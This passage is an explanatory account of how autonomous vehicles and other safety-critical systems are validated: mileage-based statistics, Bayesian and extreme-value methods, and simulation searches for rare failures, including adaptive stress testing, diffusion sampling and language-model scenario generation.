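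CARLA's usual driving score was 54.5 for BridgeDrive in that run and 39.1 for TFv6, which had stopped. The score rewards progress along the route, and BridgeDrive's extra progress outweighed its collision penalty. Each agent had only three runs at each width, so the exact position of TFv6's boundary is uncertain. The scores still show a risk in setting pass/fail rules, because a tester using only the score would have preferred BridgeDrive despite its collision.

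With more than a few parameters, scanning takes as much work as testing every combination, so testers need a search that concentrates on areas where failures are likely. Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing steer a simulator towards failures. *ScenePilot* (2026) steers it towards traffic situations in which the driving software fails although a car could physically have got through. This excludes easy situations and unavoidable collisions, such as when a pedestrian steps out a metre ahead of a fast car, from which developers learn nothing about their software.

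In scenarios with another vehicle running a red light, 93% of the situations that ScenePilot generated ended in a collision, compared with 75% when the search respected only the physical limit and 37% when it used only the estimate of risk to the driving software. For right turns, the three figures were 91%, 74% and 12%. These percentages measure how well the search finds collisions and don't indicate how often the software would crash on a road. ScenePilot also spread its situations over more of the band than either partial version did, but it covered only about 21% of the band for red lights and 35% for right turns.

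## Why rare extremes go unseen

To learn how often a failure would happen on the road, someone has to drive and count the failures. This works well for common events, such as scraped bumpers, but badly for rare ones.

### The chance of missing an event

Suppose that an event happens at an average rate of *r* per mile, that the rate never changes, and that one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of driving one mile without the event is 1 − *r*, so the chance of driving *m* miles without it is (1 − *r*)ᵐ. When *r* is small, this is almost exactly

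chance of missing the event = e⁻ʳᵐ

where e is about 2.718. Take an event that happens once in 10 million miles. A fleet that has covered 10 million miles has *rm* = 1, so its chance of never having met the event is e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance falls to 5% after 30 million miles and to 1% after 46 million.

The chance of seeing a rare event depends on exposure, meaning how much the system has operated under the conditions in which that event can happen. If the event can happen only in hail, dry miles add nothing to *m*.

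### How far without a failure

The same formula gives the distance a company must drive to support a claim about safety. If the true failure rate were *r* or worse, the chance of a clean record over *n* miles would be at most e⁻ʳⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence the company wants, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the company has to drive three times the average distance between failures without having one.

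*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That distance is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Safe cars can also fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even a car ten times safer has only a 74% chance.

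Kalra and Paddock's larger and more often quoted figure, 8.8 billion miles, is the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The uncertainty in a count of *x* random events is roughly √*x*, so the relative uncertainty is 1/√*x*. For a 95% margin of error of 20%, a tester needs to observe (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

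A third calculation covers a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. After 5 billion miles, there would be an even chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles.

| Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
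| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% better than this (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures rest on the assumption that the human death rate is fixed and known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark could change during the decades of driving needed to show that a fleet is safe.

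Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before releasing them. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

### What 271 million miles contain

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, nearly all of them in the areas around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That works out to about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

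An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a similar result. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Kalra and Paddock thought test-driving could be used to assess crash rates, but not injury or death rates. Waymo's fleet has since driven more than the 161 million miles they calculated would be needed to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate, and a much larger improvement takes fewer miles to show. The fleet has still not driven far enough to assess death rates. Its total is just short of the 275 million death-free miles in their simplest calculation, a distance over which human drivers would have caused about three deaths at the 2013 national rate. Waymo considers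 its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, and counts them together with serious injuries.

Larger fleets have shortened the wait. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months instead of 12.5 years. The 8.8 billion would still take 44 years, although a growing fleet would finish sooner. But the cars drove all these miles in service, with passengers on board and other people on the road, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove before putting its cars into service.

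A large mileage total can also include very few miles in any one extreme condition. Suppose a condition such as standing water on the road accounts for a small share of the 271.3 million miles, and the cars never had an injury crash in it. The shares in this table are assumptions, and the last column comes from the formula for a clean record.

| Assumed share of miles in the condition | Miles in the condition | Worst injury-crash rate still compatible with a clean record (95% confidence) |
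|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 million | 1 in 9.1 million miles |
| 1% | 2.7 million | 1 in 906,000 miles |
| 0.1% | 271,000 | 1 in 91,000 miles |
| 0.01% | 27,000 | 1 in 9,100 miles |

Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 265,000. For any condition that makes up less than about 0.3% of the 271 million miles, even a record of no injury crashes would not show that the cars match the average human driver. People also crash more in bad conditions, so the fair benchmark there is probably easier to beat. Combinations of conditions are rarer still. If 0.1% of miles have standing water and 1% pass through roadworks, and the two are unrelated, only about 2,700 miles have both.

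The average can also hide a serious weakness. If the cars drove 0.1% of their miles in standing water and had an injury crash every 10,000 miles there, about 150 times their overall rate, this would add 27 crashes to the record and change the headline reduction from 82% to 80%. Someone reading only the total would miss the problem, though sorting the crashes by weather would reveal it. Flooded roads did lead to one of Waymo's recalls.

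Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo's cars have driven too few miles on them.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Companies also test on the road to find and fix faults. They drive until something goes wrong, repair the cause and drive on. How well this works depends on how many different causes there are, as Koopman (2018) showed with two imaginary cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop.

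Suppose two cars each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles, so its testers can expect to see each kind about ten times. The chance of missing any particular kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the testers will almost certainly find all 100 and, with luck, can fix them.

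The second car can meet 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. Its testers also record about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every one is of a new kind, and together they cover about 1% of the kinds. After the testers fix these, the car meets a surprise once every 1.01 million miles, compared with once every million before. To halve the rate, they would have to drive about 69 billion miles.

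Both cars had about 1,000 surprises in total, but the second car has a heavy tail of them, which shows in how few are repeats. The first car's log has about ten entries for each kind, while the second car's has perhaps five kinds that occurred twice and about 990 that occurred once. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a rule that estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as the share of events whose kind has occurred exactly once. That is almost zero for the first car and 99% for the second. A company could run this check on its own incident log, although the result depends on how finely it sorts incidents into kinds. For example, a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest might count as one kind or two.

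Koopman did not prove that real roads resemble the second case, and put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. A real car presumably meets a mixture of the two. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing each failure. Cars would also need to detect when they had met something new, so that they could stay safe without knowing what it was.

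Waymo answers a version of this worry by arguing that, at millions of miles a week, many difficult situations come up regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that cars that couldn't handle them would not have such low crash rates. This is a good answer to the fear that rare events make the cars dangerous on the streets where they now drive, because a crash rate measured over a long distance includes crashes from every kind of surprise, whether or not anyone has named it. The second car's billion miles would have measured its failure rate quite accurately, but they could not have lowered that rate or been used to predict it for a place with different surprises.

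### The curse of rarity

Rare events are a problem for training as well as testing. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) named the problem. When events are very rare, most of the data contain almost no information about them, and the amount of data needed grows dramatically as they get rarer.

At each step of training a neural network, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's internal numbers should change to improve its score on each one, and applies the average change. Liu and Feng consider a case in which only a small fraction ρ of the examples, the near misses and crashes, provides information about safety. The changes from the ordinary examples average to zero in the long run, but each one adds random noise. Liu and Feng prove that if the ordinary examples are as noisy as the critical ones, the variance of the average is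 at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the ordinary examples' contributions set to zero. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger, and an equally precise adjustment requires at least a million times as many examples.

One remedy is to train only on critical examples, which requires someone to decide which ones are critical. Liu and Feng say crashes are not enough, because the network must also be trained on near misses in which the car responded correctly. Much of a crash recording may also be useless, since nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

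An older difficulty, the "curse of dimensionality", adds to this one. To map how a system behaves to within an error ε when *d* variables matter, a tester may need around (1/ε)ᵈ measurements. With an error of 0.1, that is 1,000 measurements for three variables and 10 billion for ten. Traffic has far more than ten variables. A covering array keeps the list of tests short by leaving out most combinations, and techniques that make rare events more frequent in simulation also run into problems when there are many variables.

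### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, a car industry standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers failures that occur even though nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and a correctly running program together mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) set out the standard's requirements in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, as part of a project with the car supplier Continental.

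The standard separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. A maker can build a test for a known scenario and repeat it at will. It cannot design a test for a scenario it has not thought of, but it must still show that the combined risk from all unknown scenarios is acceptably low. The standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods, then monitoring after release. For unknown scenarios, the maker can only accumulate exposure, and the formulas above give the amount needed.

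Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking:

1. Identify a hazardous behaviour. Here the car brakes hard for no reason, and the car behind may run into it.
2. Choose a benchmark. The system should not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.
3. Divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. This gives the average distance between collisions, which the maker can multiply by a safety factor.
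4. Turn the result into a test distance, on the assumption that needless braking happens at random and at a constant rate.

If human drivers had one such collision per million miles (an invented figure), the system would have to cover 3 million miles without braking needlessly, or 6 million with a safety factor of 2. The benchmark is strict in one respect, because most needless braking does not end in a collision. The maker has to repeat this for every hazardous behaviour it has identified.

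These distances are feasible for a system that only assists a driver, but impractical for cars that drive themselves, where the relevant harms include deaths. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars able to drive themselves under some conditions need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. That much testing is affordable, but it is far less than the calculation requires. They also assessed the published proposals for reducing the distance and found that all of them had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace field testing.

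### Counting what was known before the test

Kalra and Paddock's formula leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it was driven. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor states a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates it with the test results. The prior is the weak point, because a full one assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify that much detail. The details hardly matter when testing produces many failures, but they can determine the conclusion when it produces few or none.

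*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor than a full prior distribution. The main input is θ, the assessor's confidence that the car's failure rate is already at or below an engineering goal, ε. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

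For a test without failures, the most pessimistic prior allows just two possibilities. With probability θ the car only just meets the goal, and with probability 1 − θ it is only just worse than the rate *p* that the company wants to claim. Solving for the distance that brings confidence in the claim up to *C* gives, very nearly,

*n* = ln[ *C*(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − *C*)θ) ] ÷ (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the goal for an autonomous car at a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. Their formula gives 273 million for an assessor who is 50% sure, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's distance.

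The saving is real, but it depends on evidence from elsewhere. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs only five more percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a relatively simple safety subsystem that stops the car and uses no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by established methods. They would also consider how many earlier systems verified in the same way had proved sound, but driverless cars have only a short history of this kind. A safety subsystem also has to detect that something is wrong, and its designers are least likely to have provided for the surprises in a heavy tail.

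Conservative Bayesian inference is much stricter than Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation once deaths have occurred. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that a system is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles under the classical calculation and 79 billion under conservative Bayesian inference, even with 90% prior confidence.

Test data can also lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car's planned movement go ahead. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor who makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

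A better log is hard to get because when the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad also restrict each assessment to a narrow set of conditions, such as daytime driving on dry city streets at 10 to 15 m/s, and treat the next speed band as a separate set. This is statistically sound, but it leaves less driving exposure for each assessment.

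### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but both change. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases in one record. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles in each group for firm conclusions, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It judges each new release in a separate safety review before deployment. The 271 million miles are therefore evidence about a series of related software releases, and the current release drove an unstated share of them.

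Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by city. In the insurance institute's study, its crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction instead of the smallest, at 90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. The two analyses evidently count different crashes, so they do not contradict each other directly, but they would lead to different predictions for a sixth city. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, where its cars will encounter the snow that has been missing so far.

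Zhao and colleagues calculated how much old evidence still counts after such a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough to support the claim about human-level safety there, and then moves to city B. It would need to drive the following distances in B to support the same claim.

| Prior confidence that B is no more dangerous for the car than A | Further death-free miles needed in B |
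|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point requires 19 million miles of driving. The same figures apply to a software update, with the old version as A and the new one as B. Companies release updates far more often than they could drive that far.

Beyond a certain point, more good results in city A increase the test distance needed in city B. The pessimistic prior includes a small chance that the car is almost perfect in A but slightly too dangerous in B. A very long clean record in A fits that possibility better than any other, so the assessor has to give it more weight. This matches a real concern that a car may have become very good at driving in one particular city, although the effect looks like an artefact of insisting on the worst case, and few engineers would reason that way.

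### Learning from near misses

Testers can also shorten the wait by counting something more frequent than crashes. As a rough measure of safety, Liu and Feng used disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software during a test. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, although they consider it useful for planning.

Near misses are more closely connected to crashes, because a tester can measure how close each one came to a collision. One common measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses does not give the probability of a crash. Testers can estimate that probability with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height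 of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to the point of collision.

In one standard version, the tester sets a threshold for severity and looks at how far each near miss goes beyond it. For a high enough threshold, theory predicts that the chance of going beyond it by more than *y* is

(1 + ξ*y*/σ) to the power −1/ξ

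where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is 0, the expression becomes exp(−*y*/σ). Suppose that a car crosses the threshold once every 1,000 miles, and that a collision lies ten times σ beyond it.

| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that become collisions | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | None | No collisions, ever |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 22 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 million |

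The value of ξ has to be estimated from the data, and with a few hundred near misses it would be hard to tell these three values apart. The method is still limited by the shortage of evidence about extremes, because it relies on the shape of the curve where there are no data.

Published results are mixed. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to a field test of 250,000 km and got estimates that were reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Earlier, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of severity measure significantly affects the conclusions. The choice of threshold also matters. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) proposes a procedure for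 choosing it, tested on field data from Volvo cars.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted a model of this kind to sensor data from Waymo's cars and compared its predictions with held-out near misses. The predictions were too high at most sites and too low for the milder near misses. These errors occurred within the range of the data, and predicting collisions requires extrapolating beyond it.

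The method can also run after release. In the doctoral thesis *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung proposed monitoring near misses in deployed cars to detect an unsafe function before it causes harm. In a hypothetical development project, this significantly reduced the risk from releasing such a function, compared with waiting for harmful events.

Near misses could help even with a heavy tail. If each of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise produced a thousand near misses for every dangerous event, the testers would see about ten near misses of each kind in their billion miles. But this works only if the system can fail slightly as well as badly. A car that often brakes slightly late gives plenty of warning before it brakes too late. The shunting locomotive that failed to detect a wagon-sized cube would not have braked at all, and its record might have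 shown nothing unusual until there was a wagon on the track.

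## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can start every run a few seconds before the danger, so testers can skip the uneventful miles that a road fleet has to drive. But Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that if two aircraft nearly collide in one encounter out of a billion, a tester who draws encounters at random must simulate billions of them to estimate that rate reliably.

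Testers steer the simulator towards failures either to find examples, so that engineers can fix the causes, or to estimate how often the system fails, so that someone can decide whether it is safe enough. A method that works very well for one purpose can be useless for the other. ScenePilot, for example, finds collisions but cannot estimate how often they would happen.

### Making storms common and counting them less

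Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur. The tester draws dangerous conditions far more often than they would normally arise, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. If *p*(*x*) is the normal probability of a condition *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimate from *N* runs is

failure probability ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that failed

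The correction is exact on average. The tester draws *x* with probability *q*(*x*) and multiplies by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so *q*(*x*) cancels and leaves *p*(*x*).

Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds 4, on a scale where gusts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 3.2 gusts in 100,000 are that strong. Estimating the crash probability by plain random sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, by the square-root rule used earlier for road deaths, and therefore about 3.2 million runs.

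A tester who draws gusts from a bell curve centred on 4 sees a crash in half the runs. The weight of a gust *x* is exp(8 − 4*x*), so a crash in a gust of 4 counts as 1/2,981 of a crash, and one in a gust of 5 as about 1/163,000. The squared relative error of this estimate is about 4.5/*N*, so only about 450 runs are needed to bring the relative error down to 10%.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose the drone is weaker on its other side and also crashes in gusts below −3, that is, stronger than 3 from the opposite direction. These make up 135 gusts in 100,000, so they cause over 40 times as many crashes as the gusts the tester had in mind. A bell curve centred on 4 produces one about once in 800 billion draws, so the tester's 450 runs will not include any. The tester will report a crash rate of 3.2 in 100,000, with a stated error of 10%, when the true rate is 138 in 100,000.

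The formula is still correct on average, but only because about one in two billion sets of 450 runs would include such a gust, which would then have a weight of at least 485 million. The error estimate does not reveal this problem, because the tester calculates it from the runs that took place. Plain sampling would have done better here, since 3,000 ordinary runs would have included about four of these crashes.

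One safeguard is to draw some of the conditions from the normal distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share α of the draws comes from the altered distribution and the rest from the normal one, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With an even split, the limit is 2. In the drone example, 5,000 runs split evenly would include about three crashes from the unexpected direction, enough to alert the tester.

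Testers can also let a program choose where to sample. In the cross-entropy method, the program runs a batch of simulations, fits a simple curve to the conditions that came closest to failure, draws the next batch from that curve and repeats. A simple curve can miss some of the dangerous conditions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a search for sensor errors that cause collisions. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two regions and too many from a third, relatively rare one. This was also the only scenario in which a more elaborate method did not produce a higher share of runs ending in failure, so a tester who judged the methods by that share would have picked the cross-entropy method despite its uneven coverage.

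### Six steps of one in ten

Subset simulation also estimates a failure rate, but the tester doesn't have to know in advance where the failures are. It breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Run 1,000 random simulations and rank them by how close they came to failure. The closest 100 set the first threshold.
2. Use those 100 as starting points and change their conditions slightly at random. Keep a change only if the new run is also past the threshold, and accept unlikely conditions less often than likely ones. Continue until there are 1,000 runs past the threshold.
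3. Let the closest 100 of these set a second threshold, which only one ordinary run in 100 would pass.
4. Repeat until about a tenth of the runs are actual failures.

If reaching failure takes six steps, each with a probability of 1/10, the failure probability is one in a million. The tester needs about 5,500 simulations, since each step after the first reuses 100 runs from the one before. If all the runs were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need nearly 19 million runs to match it. The true error is larger because runs that start from the same point resemble one another.

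The procedure depends on near misses. If a drone drifts further off course as the wind rises, the tester can set a series of thresholds for the drift, each closer to failure. The tester might have no such thresholds for the shunting locomotive that failed to detect a wagon-sized cube, because it would either brake normally or not at all.

The slight changes also have to produce believable traffic. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for driving software that first learns from recordings how cars normally follow one another, then generates increasingly dangerous situations from that pattern.

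### The likeliest way to fail

Adaptive stress testing serves the other purpose, finding failures. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and tries to make the system fail in the most probable way. The version in Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), *Adaptive Stress Testing*, scores the program as follows:

- If the run ends in a failure, the program gets a large reward.
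- If it ends without one, the program loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing.
- At every time step, the program also gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which costs it more for an unlikely disturbance.

The logarithm turns the product of successive disturbances' probabilities into a sum. Suppose a drone would crash after either one gust of 4 followed by calm or two gusts of 2 in a row. On the standard normal scale, a gust *x* lowers the score by *x*²/2 points, so the single gust lowers it by 8 and the pair by 2 + 2 = 4. The pair scores higher because it is e⁴, or about 55, times likelier. Without the log-probability term, the search would return mostly failures that no design could prevent, such as an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment.

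Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems to be about 20 to 40 seconds away. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a way to reach a failure from 18 of 100 starting encounters between two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 involving three.

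Neither figure is a failure rate. In about 6 million randomly simulated encounters, a later prototype had near-collisions at a rate of 1.7 per 10,000. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters are not known to be safe, because the search may have missed a route to a near-collision.

In several of the failures the search found, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react, so the one told to climb began climbing from below the other. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three received the same instruction and stayed level with one another. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it, which suggests that the search found real weaknesses.

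Other failures were less useful. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just before the two passed. The simulation made this look more likely than it is because it left out the earlier alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic. The search finds the failure that is most likely in the simulator, so any gap in the simulator distorts the ranking.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ACAS X handles worse than TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They ran two simulations side by side and rewarded the search program when only one ended in a near-collision. They kept the ten best results from each of 2,700 starting encounters, or 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. A search for the reverse found 39 cases. ACAS X did better, as it did in random simulations, but the 28 cases showed a drawback of alerting later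 than TCAS. The delay avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

### More than one way to fail

Adaptive stress testing tends to find one route to failure and then repeat it, so engineers may fix that fault without ever discovering the others. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tried to generate the whole range of failures, in proportion to how likely each one is.

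One method uses a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. During training, noise is gradually added to examples until it obscures them, and the model learns to reverse the process so that it can turn fresh noise into new examples. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances, each labelled with how close it brought the system to failure. The tester uses the model to generate sequences intended to come closer to failure than most of those so far, simulates them, retrains the model on the most dangerous ones and repeats until the model produces failures.

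Delecki and colleagues compared the methods on five problems. To see what the true failures looked like, they first collected 1,000 for each problem by plain sampling. One problem was a system that stops an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground. Another was a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Collecting the lander's failures took 2 billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, whereas each search method was given 100,000 simulations.

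| Problem | Method | Generated runs that failed | True failures with a generated one close by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | None |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced the most failures but missed nearly all the variety among the true failures. The last column is the one that matters for safety, but a tester can fill it in only after collecting the true failures by brute-force sampling. If a system is so reliable that this sampling finds no failures, the tester cannot tell how much a search has missed.

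### A commercial truck

Most tests of these methods have used simple driving programs written for research. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reported the first trial of adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling on the planning software of a commercial autonomous truck. Three of the authors work for the trucking company Torc Robotics, which supported the study.

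In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. The search controls only the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The typical lengthwise error is 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or about 2 m for a vehicle 50 m ahead. A run fails if the truck and the other vehicle collide.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs ending in collision | Computing cost per collision |
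|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | None | 2,000 | 0 | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

A standard research driving program crashed in 40.1% of random runs in the same kind of test, so the commercial software was much harder to break. Even counting the simulations used to train them, both searches broke the commercial software with fewer simulations than random sampling had used without finding a failure.

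The truck's failure rate is still unknown. Under the formula for a clean record, it could be as high as 1 in 670 runs even after 2,000 runs without a collision, and neither search gives a tighter estimate. The 94.6% measures how well the learning program had been trained to cause crashes.

Under the study's noise formula, the collisions found by adaptive stress testing were far less likely than the diffusion model's, even though adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failures. Its collisions also followed much the same pattern, in which the learning program pushed the other vehicle's apparent position to the right and then to the left, although only the leftward error was needed to cause a collision.

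The diffusion model's test runs included nine collisions. Warner and colleagues judged four of them unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which is beyond its physical limit. They attributed the other five to the planning software. The 1,300 simulations yielded only these five avoidable collisions, which may come from one fault or as many as five, but the random runs had not revealed any of these faults.

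To help engineers diagnose the failures, Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce 300 of the stress-testing collisions to three typical patterns of error. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The trained program also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which they moved the cut-in 5 m closer or further away.

The noise formula is assumed, not measured from a real sensor. Warner and colleagues defend it as an upper limit because a sensor that meets the specification makes smaller errors, so the truck should be at least as safe with it. That argument covers the size of the errors but not their timing. The formula treats the error at each time step as independent, so an error of more than one standard deviation to the left, 20 steps in a row, has a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. A slightly misaligned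 sensor could make that error continuously, and the search would then rank a plausible fault among the least likely.

### Scenarios from generative models

These methods all vary quantities already in the simulator, but generative AI models can also propose the situation itself. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) had language models design obstacle courses for a simulated robot. They use "edge case" to mean a rare situation at the boundary of the ODD. The robot has to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in a round room, in order and without hitting anything.

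One language model reads a description of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, and writes four layouts. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. Ordinary software checks the format, and the robot attempts each layout 50 times in simulation. If the robot does badly, the first model writes variations on that layout; otherwise, it tries a different kind of layout. The system runs on a laptop.

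Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about 82% of its runs in layouts from one random generator and about 80% in layouts from the other. In the proposed layouts, it completed fewer runs and hit more obstacles. The models' descriptions helped with the diagnosis. Two of the three worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point.

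It isn't clear how much of this success came from clever layouts and how much from crowding the room. The models usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, which a tester using boundary-value analysis would also have tried, while the two random generators spread their choices over the whole range. The study did not include a random generator that always used the maximum, which would have helped separate the two effects.

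The plausibility checks were only partly effective. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the room from the instructions, the models produced obstacles larger than the permitted maximum. When they removed the description of the robot, obstacles appeared on its starting point. Even with every description and the second model in place, some layouts had more than 10 obstacles. Hodge and colleagues recommend catching such errors with ordinary code, which can count obstacles reliably. They also list a failure in which the gap leading to a tile was narrower than the robot, so some of the timeouts may have occurred in layouts that no robot could have finished.

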